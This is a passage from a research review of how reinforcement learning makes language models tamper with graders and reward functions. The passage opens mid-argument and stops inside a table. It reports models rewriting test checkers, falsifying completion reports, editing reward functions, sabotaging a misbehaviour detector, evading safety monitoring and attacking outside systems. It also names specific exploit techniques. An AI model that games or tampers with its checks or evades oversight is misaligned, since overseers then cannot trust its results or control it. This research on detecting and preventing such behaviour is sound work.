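$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\Delta, \qquad t = \frac{1}{\Delta}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} \approx \frac{8.3}{\Delta}.$$

With the same starting rate and the same payoff gap, the two methods differ almost 500-fold in how long tampering takes to become common.

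With group-average training, chance also affects whether tampering is reinforced. If 1 in 4,000 attempts involves tampering, only 0.4% of groups of 16 contain a tampering attempt. With 16 such groups per training step, a tampering attempt appears about every 16 steps. If it passes and the other 15 attempts in its group fail, its advantage is 3.9. If honest attempts never pass and tampering always does, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes the average early update about 3.9 times as large as under plain policy gradient. Tampering still grows far more slowly than under natural gradient.

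Prime Intellect's experiments provide a rough comparison with real training. In a separate set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different hidden word. The table scales both formulas to match the run for "forgotten", which appeared in 7.81% of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps.

| Hidden word | Initial frequency | Natural gradient | Observed steps to one half | Plain policy gradient |
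|---|---|---|---|---|
| "midnight" | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 47 |
| "copper" | 0.31% | 26 | 45 | 220 |
| "Tuesday" | 0.16% | 29 | Just over half not yet reached at 100 (47.7%) | 420 |

The more common words grew about as fast as the natural-gradient formula predicts, and the rare ones grew at rates between the two formulas' predictions. Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks grow slowly but are still a risk. That seems right for a rate of 1 in 600, but the experiment didn't test much lower rates. The listed frequencies match counts out of 640 samples, so the lowest may be based on a single appearance of "Tuesday".

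A developer can't use this arithmetic to predict how many steps a real run will take. Its time unit is not a training step, and it treats growth as smooth even though the first few tampering successes depend on luck. Honest success rates also change during training, which changes the gap in expected reward between tampering and honest work. Most importantly, a real model uses the same weights for every task, so successful tampering on one problem can make tampering more likely on others.

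### Predicting the onset with SimHack

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses real training runs to estimate these effects between problems. Its simulator predicts when reward hacking will become dominant in a run that has not started. The paper defines this onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks.

SimHack ignores the model's weights. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct answer, a hack and anything else. To set the initial probabilities for the `run_tests()` loophole, the model answers each problem 1,024 times before training. The simulator then repeats a short cycle:

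1. It selects the problems for the next step and draws a set of outcomes for each one from the current probabilities.
2. It converts their rewards into advantages by comparing attempts at the same problem.
3. It updates the probabilities for every problem, including those that were not in the batch.

Let $z_t$ be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of a correct answer and of a hack, for all problems together. Apart from a smoothing term, the update is

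$$z_{t+1}=z_t+\eta_t\,(A_t\odot z_t+b_t).$$

Here $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes that have already occurred, and $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on the outcomes in the current batch and on how strongly each problem affects the others, which SimHack learns from earlier runs. Because the outcomes are random, repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onsets.

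For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then predicted the onset for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight training recipes, which differed in the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem or the learning rate. They compared 100 simulations of each recipe with ten real runs.

| Method | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
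|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

SimHack predicted the typical onset better than five real runs of the same recipe, which also shows how much the onset varies by chance. Both methods had zero error for one recipe with a low learning rate, probably because its runs never reached the onset, in which case Deng and colleagues record the last step of the run. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error would be 12.9%. SimHack's advantage nearly disappeared for the earliest fifth of onsets, where its loss was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the real runs. Those early cases would matter most to developers who want to stop training before hacking takes over.

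A higher rate of hacking before training did not always lead to an earlier onset. More attempts per problem tended to make the onset earlier, probably because the model discovered the loophole sooner. Starting with the easiest problems also led to an earlier onset than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when there are few correct answers to reinforce instead of hacks.

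They also used SimHack to choose four new orders for the problems. In real runs, the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the model did slightly better at honest programming before the onset. Fitting the simulator took about 133 GPU hours, versus about 49 for one run of the larger model, so the simulator saves money when developers have several recipes to compare.

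The results cover only two loopholes and two sizes of the same model. One is `run_tests()`, and the other is hard-coding the answers to visible examples, which is gaming. The new runs must draw on the same pool of problems as the earlier ones. Most importantly, SimHack needs earlier runs in which someone has labelled the hacks, so it can help developers delay tampering they already know how to detect but can't reveal a loophole that nobody has noticed.

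A low rate of visible tampering partway through a training run is weak evidence that the rate will stay low. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a score obtained by probing a model during training. Models that hacked in fewer than 5% of attempts but had a high score were hacking at a rate of 37% twenty steps later, while models that already hacked in 15% to 30% of attempts but had a low score reached only 25%.

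## Experiments in which cheating the grader was rewarded

Several research teams have trained language models against graders deliberately left open to tampering, and in most of these experiments tampering became more common. The policy-gradient formula predicts this whenever tampering earns more reward. The experiments differ more in how models first came to tamper successfully, which matters because training cannot reinforce something a model never does. Some models found an exploit by chance, while others had imitated a model that cheated, learned about exploits from invented documents, or read a description of them in the prompt.

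### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which the model combines a few numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives two files and must return both, one with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other with the function that checks the answer. It can edit either file. According to the prompt, an attempt earns reward only if the test passes. Because arithmetic is easy to verify, Khalifa and colleagues could tell whether each attempt passed the test and whether it solved the original problem. A model can pass without solving the problem only by changing something it was supposed to leave alone.

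Eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were first trained by reinforcement learning alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although the loophole was available throughout.

Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by training it to imitate a stronger model's answers. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the test, a common filter. o4-mini sometimes overrode the check when it could not find a solution, so about 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining examples were cheats. After training on these examples, the models that had resisted cheating still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate to 80–90% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and in the final tests the Qwen2.5 model cheated on 96.3% of problems.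 Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the imitation data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B hardly ever cheated and solved about 78% of the problems. This is good evidence that a few bad examples caused the cheating. The share of cheats seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after imitating the original data, but about 80% of the time after imitating 2,000 examples of which only 100 were cheats.

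The bad examples also influenced which exploit a model learned. Qwen2.5-7B learned reward-function tampering. It nearly always rewrote the checking function to accept anything, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without any examples, cheated in about 60% of its attempts. It used input tampering, leaving the checking function intact but giving it a false target. In one problem, it had to reach 57 but got 175, so it edited the file to make 175 the target.

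Training on the game also made models cheat on other tasks. A judging model examined Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Of the solutions that passed the visible tests, it flagged 3% as cheating before any of this training and 38% afterwards. The training had rewarded tampering, but most of the new cheats gamed the tests by hard-coding the expected answers.

### Replacing the test function

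The LeetCode experiments have a smaller loophole, which is that the model can redefine the grader's `run_tests()` function. Before training, Wong and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did this, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. At that rate, with 256 answers per training step, there would be about one attempt every four or five steps. The prompt named the function but did not hint that the model could redefine it.

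The model typically took 80 to 100 training steps to start exploiting the loophole regularly. After 200 steps, it cheated on about 79% of new problems, while a copy trained without the loophole almost never did. In another 14% of answers, the model wrote a correct program but replaced the tests anyway. Replacing the tests earned no extra reward in those cases, but training reinforced it along with the correct program.

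A model might replace the tests because it misunderstands what they are for, so Wong and colleagues tried a prompt that explained in more detail how the tests worked. In the single run with this prompt, the model still learned to cheat, but only about 21% of the time. Misunderstanding may therefore explain part of the original rate. They also describe the loophole as a mistake a researcher could easily make, since all it takes is for the grader to load its tests before running the model's code.

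Wu and Tang's models often rewrote the tests from the start, so the experiment did not depend on a rare discovery. Wu and Tang call these early attempts failed hacking, but the models may have been writing tests as programmers often do, and learned only later that a test that cannot fail earns more reward. Wu and Tang chose two models released before reinforcement learning with automatic checks became standard, to avoid models that had already learned to cheat in earlier training.

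Tampering replaced honest problem-solving in these runs. When Wu and Tang later took away access to the tests, the Phi model solved 1.2% of new LeetCode problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy that had never had access. On HumanEval it scored 57.3% and the copy scored 68.2%, so it had kept most of its programming ability.

Wu and Tang could also detect the tampering from the models' internal activity. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday subjects, one describing a shortcut and the other an honest approach, and found a direction in that activity that separated the two. The same direction distinguished tampering from other answers, scoring 97 on a scale where guessing scores 50. Reducing the reward for answers with a high reading along this direction lowered the Phi model's tampering rate from 99.9% to 24.9%. Wu and Tang acknowledge that developers can more easily deny models access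 to the tests, and that production systems don't usually grant it.

A related paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, uses two environments. In the first, a Qwen model does coding tasks and can overwrite its tests. The second consists of medical conversations in which the reward depends partly on flattery. Flattery there earns reward without changing the grader, so it is gaming rather than tampering.

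### Editing the score and grading one's own answers

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 paper from a team led by Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research, describes four training games, two of which give the model more direct control over the reward. In one of those two, the model submits its program in a structured file with a score field it can edit. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models consistently learned to exploit this system, for instance by changing the score instead of solving the task. This alters the stored score, so it is reward-function tampering even if the tests still work.

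In the other game, the model answers a question and reports whether its answer is correct. The trainers audit some of these reports. When audits were rare, models learned to claim success whether or not their answers were correct. For example, a claim of success might earn a reward of 1, or 0 if an audit finds it false. If the trainers audit one answer in ten, a false claim earns 0.9 on average, so learning to answer correctly could add only 0.1. The false report is input tampering because it corrupts information the scoring rule relies on but leaves the rule itself intact.

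According to IBM Research, the models found the self-grading exploit by chance, received a reward and then repeated it. Its article gives no rates, which makes these games hard to compare with the other experiments. IBM Research also describes the exploits as broadly transferable, while the paper's abstract more cautiously describes them as transferring "in structured but limited ways". Models that imitated a cheating teacher also learned to cheat, which fits Khalifa and colleagues' results with o4-mini. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning lasted longer than those learned by imitation.

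### Anthropic's production environments

Researchers set up all of these loopholes themselves. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and the research group Redwood Research instead trained a model on real programming environments from Anthropic's production training. They chose environments that were vulnerable to reward hacking.

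The researchers told the model about the exploits instead of leaving it to find them. In one version, the prompt described the exploits. In the other, the model first trained on *synthetic documents*, invented texts such as news articles and blog posts that described the exploits as if they were common knowledge. The prompts during reinforcement learning then did not need to mention the exploits.

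There were three main exploits:

- The program ends with a code that signals success before the tests have run.
- The program returns an object that counts as equal to anything the tests compare it with.
- The model adds a settings file that makes the testing software record failures as passes.

All three interfere with the grader or its input. The third is the clearest case of reward-function tampering because it changes the result the grader reports.

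The model learned to use the exploits, as the researchers had expected, but it also began to misbehave in other ways. According to the researchers' summary, quoted by thezvi in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, this other misbehaviour began exactly when the model learned to cheat. The model considered malicious goals, cooperated with people who wanted to do harm, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the study's code, it deliberately wrote a poor tool for detecting its own misbehaviour. Researchers call this spread from a narrow habit to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

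Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts only partly helped. The model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in longer tasks where it used tools. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing exploits from succeeding. According to thezvi, the effect was roughly half as strong if exploits failed half the time, but removing examples of cheating from the training data did not help. Khalifa and colleagues' filter did work, but they removed another model's cheats before reinforcement learning began, and they measured cheating rather than its wider effects.

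This experiment shows that tampering could earn reward in some of the environments that a leading developer actually used. It is much weaker evidence about how often a model would start tampering unaided, because MacDiarmid and colleagues chose the environments for their flaws and gave the model the knowledge it needed to exploit them. Yudelson and Ivanov mention in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find exploits without documents or prompts.

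### Repeating the experiment with open models

Outside researchers had no access to Claude's weights or the details of Anthropic's training, so Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, and made a set of programming-contest problems vulnerable to the same three exploits. They kept only hard problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve about 5% of them.

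When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to use them under most training settings. The instruction did not affect the score, so it did not reduce the reward for tampering. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a similar result with four open models. Forbidding the exploits delayed and reduced their use but did not prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised what they were doing.

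Synthetic documents worked less reliably. Golechha and colleagues trained each model on about 70,000 of them. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models then mentioned the specific exploits in 25–30% of their answers, up from 0–7% before training. But they still hardly ever used the exploits without encouragement. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to tamper after Golechha and colleagues changed the settings to encourage more exploration. The two GPT-OSS models learned to tamper only when the prompts also described the exploits.

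The wider misbehaviour was also less consistent than in Anthropic's experiments. A misbehaviour score combining several tests reached 12.8% in the worst run with documents alone and 8.6% in the worst reported run with prompts alone. Much of the increase came from a test in which the model could frame a colleague for wrongdoing, which it did 65% of the time in one run. Learning to tamper does not fully explain these scores, because the documents had already raised them for two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, and the smaller Olmo model also became slightly worse when trained with the exploits disabled.

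In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a correct program would fail. The prompt described two exploits: ending the program before the tests ran, which is tampering, and hard-coding the expected answers, which is gaming. Models that learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt after only 24 training steps, and their misbehaviour on other evaluations rose at the same time. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

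### Telling the model that cheating is acceptable

MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented the wider misbehaviour by adding a line to the training prompt that told the model reward hacking was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to cheat, but elsewhere it behaved much like a model that had not. A likely explanation is that a model learns to defy its developers more generally when it cheats against their wishes, but not when it has their permission.

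Inoculation prompting doesn't stop training from reinforcing tampering, and may speed it up. When Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt, the models learned to cheat with all of them, and learned fastest when the prompt encouraged cheating. They found no clear reduction in misbehaviour, and in two of the tests the highest rates came with inoculation prompts. But they ran each version only once, using one small model and a training penalty that they later suspected had reduced misbehaviour in every run.

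Jose and Stastny ran five training runs per condition. Models trained with inoculation prompts cheated but otherwise scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. This is stronger evidence that inoculation prompting can work, though it comes from a single model and environment.

Experiments differ on whether a model keeps tampering after training, once the permission is gone. Khalifa and colleagues told their models exactly how to override the checking function. The models did so almost every time during training and almost never once the instruction was removed. Wong and colleagues got mixed results with Qwen: some runs ended with little cheating, but in others the model had learned the habit almost completely. Even where describing the exact loophole works, developers can describe only the loopholes they already know about.

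Inoculating a model in advance would be more convenient, because it would protect the model in later training that the developer doesn't control. Jose and Stastny tried this with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The documents seemed to work at first. The model spoke more favorably of reward hacking, defended this view in debates, and rated its own cheating more highly.

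Reinforcement learning then made these models more misaligned than models that had read no such documents. Their average scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents or an inoculation prompt. They also learned to cheat faster, after 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run. Inoculation prompts still reduced their misbehaviour, though one did so unreliably.

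Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override an association between cheating and bad behaviour that the model had learned from ordinary text. In another experiment, they used documents to create a new association, between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences. Models trained on these documents became more likely to reason this way about morality after they learned to cheat. This supports their explanation, but the two sets of documents differed in other ways, and much more training of this kind might still override the original association. A model's stated approval of reward hacking poorly predicted how later training would affect it.

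### Where the first successes came from

The table compares what the main experiments gave their models to start with.

| Experiment | Source of the first successes | Why tampering paid |
|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone | Chance, with both files open to editing | The same kind of edit worked on every problem |
| Khalifa and colleagues, after imitation | Fewer than 200 cheats by o4-mini | The same |
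| Wong and colleagues | Rare attempts, with the test function named in the prompt | Hard problems and one reusable trick |
| Wu and Tang | Frequent test-writing from the first step | Hard problems and one reusable trick |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Documents or prompts | Environments chosen for their flaws |
| Golechha and colleagues | Documents or prompts | Very hard problems and three reusable tricks |
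| Jose and Stastny | Prompts, in some runs with documents as well | Tests that correct programs failed |

Ordinary training is unlikely to include a prompt that explains how to defeat the grader. It could more easily include bad examples like those in *Countdown-Code*, where o4-mini cheated without being asked to and a common filter left its cheats in the data. Golechha and colleagues point out that documents about reward hacking could easily end up in pretraining data, and may already be there. Their GPT-OSS results suggest that such documents would not always be enough to start tampering.

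Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of coding environments without giving them any documents or prompts about the exploits. Both models still found their first exploits fairly easily. Yudelson and Ivanov had tried to make sure that no single exploit would work on every task in one environment, but GPT-OSS learned to replace `bash`, the program that runs commands, with one that always signalled success.

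The researchers chose or built environments that could be exploited, and they ordered the tasks to encourage the models to find exploits, but Kimi never found one in a set of program-repair tasks. GPT-OSS 120B discovered exploits on its own in this experiment, yet in Golechha and colleagues' experiment it failed to use the ones it had read about, so the environment and training method must matter as well as the model.

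Neither model developed the wider misbehaviour. Both scored close to zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests, except that Kimi failed one of them about as often before training as after it. This held even when the models were told in the strongest terms never to cheat, which might have been expected to make cheating more corrupting. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that synthetic documents may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jose and Stastny saw misbehaviour spread in runs without documents. But the prompts in those runs described the exploits, so the model still had an idea of reward hacking before it learned to do it.

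## Experiments in which milder gaming led to tampering

In most of the experiments so far, models tampered because tampering itself earned reward. But a model might start tampering after training that rewarded only milder cheating, such as flattery. In that case, keeping the grader out of reach during training would prevent tampering from being reinforced directly, but the model might still tamper as soon as someone gave it access. Even rare tampering of this kind could provide the first successes for training to reinforce.

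### A curriculum of gameable tasks

Denison and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect at Anthropic, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a language model on a *curriculum*, a series of tasks that ran from mild cheating to more serious cheating, and then gave it a chance to edit what appeared to be its own reward function. They used a "helpful-only" model, meaning one whose training had taught it to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, rebuilt the curriculum with almost the same prompts. Their version has five tasks:

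| Task | What the user wants | What earns a high score | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | An answer to a multiple-choice question on which the user has just given an opinion | Agreeing with the user | Yes |
| Flattery | A rating from 1 to 5 for some deliberately bad poems | A rating of at least 3 | Yes |
| Checklist with a warning | A report on whether a checklist for an expensive training run is complete, which it is not | Reporting that it is complete | Yes |
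| Checklist without the warning | The same | The same | Yes |
| Reward tampering | The number of training episodes so far | Editing the reward function so that it returns a positive number | No |

The warning is a note at the top of the checklist saying that the user will look for false reports. From the second task onwards, the model can run simple commands. The prompt tells it that it is in reinforcement learning and names the folder that holds the training code.

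In the last task, nothing in that folder answers the user's question. The model finds a reward function that always returns the same number, and a test that checks whether anyone has changed the function. The test's filename indicates that it blocks reward hacking. To tamper without being caught, the model has to edit both the function and the test.

Like Denison and colleagues, McKee-Reid and colleagues used *expert iteration*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and the researchers train it to imitate the attempts that score above a threshold. The resulting model then attempts the next task. In these tasks only cheating scores above the threshold, so the model learns only from examples of cheating. McKee-Reid and colleagues point out that cheating would usually make up a small part of more realistic training data. Denison and colleagues got similar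 results in a version where the reward depended partly on the model being helpful, harmless and honest.

Agreeing with a user and overrating poems are gaming rather than tampering, because they leave the reward process unchanged. The checklist tasks are harder to classify. In the prompt's scenario, the user relies on the model's report, so a false report corrupts the evidence. But in training, the researchers used a rule that deliberately rewarded false reports, so the model did not deceive the real grader. Either way, the curriculum never rewarded the model for changing a reward function.

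### How much the rare edits can tell us

Turner cites 8 edits to the reward function in about 33,000 trials, or roughly 1 in 4,000, and takes the low rate as support for his view that models do not care to tamper. None of the edits changed a real reward because, as Hahm and colleagues point out, the edited files played no part in the model's training. Even if the model had edited the function in every trial, training would not have reinforced the edits. The experiment is therefore evidence about how a learned habit generalizes to new situations, but not about whether training would strengthen tampering once it had appeared.

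The low rate is also hard to interpret, because the model could have been willing to tamper but bad at it. It had no text editor, so it had to rewrite the function using basic commands. According to McKee-Reid and colleagues, the tasks get technically harder as well as requiring more willingness to deceive. The rate also depends on what counts as tampering. Both teams separately tracked how often a model also edited the test, since the tampering would otherwise have been noticed.

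The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes from the curriculum that faulty graders can teach a model a general habit of exploiting the source of its reward. This seems too strong a conclusion to draw from behaviour that occurred about once in 4,000 trials. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues are more cautious in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which reviews 19 studies of eight properties that might make AI systems hard to control, including reward hacking. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered it fully and had results that would apply outside the laboratory.

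The review rated reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than how likely something is to happen. Standard countermeasures had not eliminated the step from simple gaming to tampering, but tampering remained rare, and nobody had confirmed that it emerges under natural conditions. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it does not include the much larger experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026.

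### Letting a model see its score

Denison and colleagues suspected that the more serious forms of cheating might be too complex for a model to discover by itself. McKee-Reid and colleagues tested this with four of OpenAI's 2024 models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. Unlike Denison and colleagues' model, all four had received ordinary training to be helpful, harmless and honest.

McKee-Reid and colleagues let a model attempt a task, told it its reward, and asked it to think about how to do better. The model then tried again in the same conversation, where it could read its earlier attempts and reflections. They call this *in-context reinforcement learning*, although the model's weights don't change.

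On the checklist without the warning, GPT-4o-mini never cheated in about 10,000 separate attempts. With reflection, it cheated in 2% of 512 conversations. The three stronger models' rates rose from just above zero to as high as 97%. Each conversation contains several attempts, which would raise the rate a little even if reflection had no effect. For example, GPT-4o cheated in 0.2% of its single attempts, so five independent attempts would include a cheat about 1% of the time, which is far too low to explain rates near 97%.

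With reflection, unlike in ordinary training, the model can see its reward and act on it before the episode ends. This is a modest version of Cohen's camera experiment, in which an agent tests where its reward comes from. Even so, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini edited the reward function in any of these conversations. There were also no edits in single attempts, across 10,240 trials with GPT-4o-mini, 1,024 with GPT-4o and 256 with o1-mini.

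McKee-Reid and colleagues then used reflection to collect training examples. They put GPT-4o-mini through the curriculum three times with one attempt per conversation and three times with up to five. The limit on how much text the model could write was the same in both cases. In the final tests, the model had one attempt at each task and no chance to reflect.

The model edited its reward function in two of the three runs that used reflection, though very rarely, and in none of the ordinary runs. In one of these cases, it wrote that the edit would "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score". Its reasoning was often less coherent when it cheated. In the checklist tasks, for instance, it sometimes tried to finish the missing items, although the prompt said it was too late.

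The comparison between the two methods is weak. Two of the ordinary runs produced so few examples of cheating on the first checklist that McKee-Reid and colleagues stopped them early, so only one ordinary run covered all four training tasks. They tested that model 1,024 times. If it had tampered at the rate Turner gives for the 2024 experiment, the expected number of edits would have been about 0.25, so finding none is very weak evidence of a lower rate. The training sets were tiny, with as few as 10 examples for a task, and McKee-Reid and colleagues say that the small scale limits what they can conclude about production training.

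Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn to edit a reward function without any example of doing so. It also makes a low rate in single attempts less reassuring, at least for milder cheating, because models that almost never falsified the checklist on the first try often did so after a few rounds of feedback.

### Learning from harmless examples

The curriculum involved lying to users, so it may have taught the model to be dishonest in general. Taylor and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out this explanation with the School of Reward Hacks dataset. It contains 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 kinds of low-stakes task, such as writing a poem, an email or a simple function. In each one, a user asks for something and says how they will score the answer, for example by counting polite phrases or running a few tests. The assistant then gives a poor answer that scores well. GPT-4o wrote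 the dialogues, and a second filter based on the same model removed any with harmful or dishonest content.

Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of Qwen3 to imitate these answers. The training used no reinforcement learning, so the models received no reward. Afterwards, the models cheated in new ways. They preferred graders who knew less and were likely to miss a bad answer, and when they could write their own reward functions, they wrote ones that gave the maximum score.

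These last two tests come closest to tampering, but they aren't quite the same as what the 2024 model did. A model that accepts an offer to choose its grader or write its reward function hasn't broken into anything, and whether it has tampered depends on what the person making the offer expected. In a harder test, the model played chess through a command line. To cheat, it had to read the chess program's code, find a weakness and alter the game to record a win. The trained model tried to cheat in 94% of games without being told to.

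However, when told to cheat at chess, the trained model succeeded in only 8% of games, down from 27% before training. A model trained on ordinary answers had a similar problem, so the likely cause is that the training dialogues were only one exchange long, while cheating at chess takes many steps. In this experiment, the model became more willing to cheat but less able to, which supports the suspicion that a low success rate can hide a strong tendency to try.

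In each training example, the assistant does more of whatever the user's scoring rule mentions, so a model could also have learned to do just that, without learning anything about getting a high score. One reader proposed adding matching examples in which the rule penalizes something, and a member of the team agreed that the dataset could not separate this explanation from the one in which models learn to seek a high score. The team had seen some evidence for the simpler explanation. On some questions, the trained models were worse than the originals at avoiding behaviour that they had just read would lose them reward. The simpler explanation works less well for the choice of graders and the chess game, where there is no list of features to imitate.

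Mixing many ordinary dialogues into the training data did not stop the gaming from spreading. This partly answers the worry that the 2024 curriculum was unrealistic because every training example was a cheat. GPT-4.1 also gave disturbing answers on unrelated subjects, such as plans for a dictatorship, but not when it was trained only on programming examples. Taylor and colleagues say that more realistic tasks and training methods are needed to confirm their results.

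### Hacker-Opus

Anthropic has since run a much larger experiment using real training environments. In the summer of 2026, several AI models went beyond the limits of cybersecurity tests. In one case, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown weakness to escape a sealed sandbox. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three other incidents. It suspected that flawed training environments had contributed, because a model that learns to cheat in training might take more harmful shortcuts later.

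Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of this idea. The company's researchers trained an Opus-class model, a large model of the kind Anthropic sells, by reinforcement learning on 80 environments from its real training programme. They chose environments that a model had exploited in at least one earlier run or that a quality review had found exploitable. They called the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

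The model learned to cheat in these environments, and its behaviour in other tests became much worse. Anthropic says the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The model also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. While doing these things, it often wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to get a high score or satisfy the grader.

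Some of the tests imitated the summer's incidents. In a simulation of the OpenAI case, Hacker-Opus attacked the system that installed its software, stole credentials and moved through the surrounding network. It tried to get the answer key from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and to take over the grader. Taking over the grader is tampering by the definitions used here, while stealing an answer key is gaming because the grader still works as before. In another version, the model found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus confirmed that the target appeared to be real, then attacked it.

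The starting checkpoint, the same model before this training, never launched an unauthorized attack in the simulations. Anthropic also tested several of its public models, and none behaved as badly as Hacker-Opus. Those models had also gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning, but in environments that Anthropic had tried to screen for flawed graders. Comparing Hacker-Opus with them therefore helps separate the effect of flawed graders from that of additional training, which the starting checkpoint alone can't do.

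### When no grader was visible

Hacker-Opus behaved well in tests that had no obvious grader. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it to. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or plan for reward beyond the current episode. When they added a prompt saying that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see, it did some of the things it had refused to do.

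In MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, by contrast, misbehaviour spread much more widely. Hacker-Opus behaves well in ungraded tests, and the researchers say it is very hard to tell from ordinary tests of its behaviour that anything is wrong. A developer who tests only conversations and everyday requests could easily conclude that such a model is safe, although it would tamper with a grader if it saw one.

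The boundary between graded and ungraded work may not always be this clear. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies. Some of its training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model had started writing these notes in tasks that didn't. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environments. The notes were at most a mild form of gaming, but they show that a habit of addressing the grader can spread to tasks where no grader appears.

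### How far the Hacker-Opus result goes

Anthropic's researchers consider their experiment a plausible stand-in for a real training run in which the developer makes no serious effort to prevent cheating. But even a careless developer would have many sound environments along with the flawed ones, while every environment in this experiment was chosen because it could be exploited. Khalifa and colleagues found that the share of cheats among the examples a model imitated mattered more than the number of cheats, so mixing the same 80 environments with several thousand sound ones might make the effect much weaker. However, Taylor and colleagues' models learned to cheat even when the cheating examples were heavily diluted. Neither result is conclusive for large-scale reinforcement learning.

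The tests were also simulations, in which another language model invented the result of every command that Hacker-Opus ran. A model may act more recklessly if it suspects that nothing is real. Such suspicion can't easily explain the whole result, because the starting checkpoint and the public models went through the same cybersecurity simulations and behaved better. Hacker-Opus also attacked outside systems after writing that they were real, though writing this doesn't prove that it believed it.

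The choice of environments also makes it harder to tell whether tampering can appear without having been rewarded. Anthropic says only that the 80 environments were open to reward hacking, a term that covers both gaming and tampering. The production environments that MacDiarmid and colleagues used were open to tampering. If some of the 80 had similar flaws, Hacker-Opus may have earned reward for tampering before anyone gave it access to its reward function. Its willingness to edit the function would still be a kind of generalization, but from one form of tampering to another.

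Anthropic concludes that its earlier work on finding flawed environments is a major reason its public models behave better. The comparison fits this explanation but doesn't separate the effect of that work from other possible causes, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training is the only cause of such incidents.

### Comparing 2024 with 2026

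The two Anthropic experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result, even though they appear to measure the same tendency two years apart.

| | Denison and colleagues, 2024 | Hacker-Opus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | A short series of artificial tasks | 80 real environments with known flaws |
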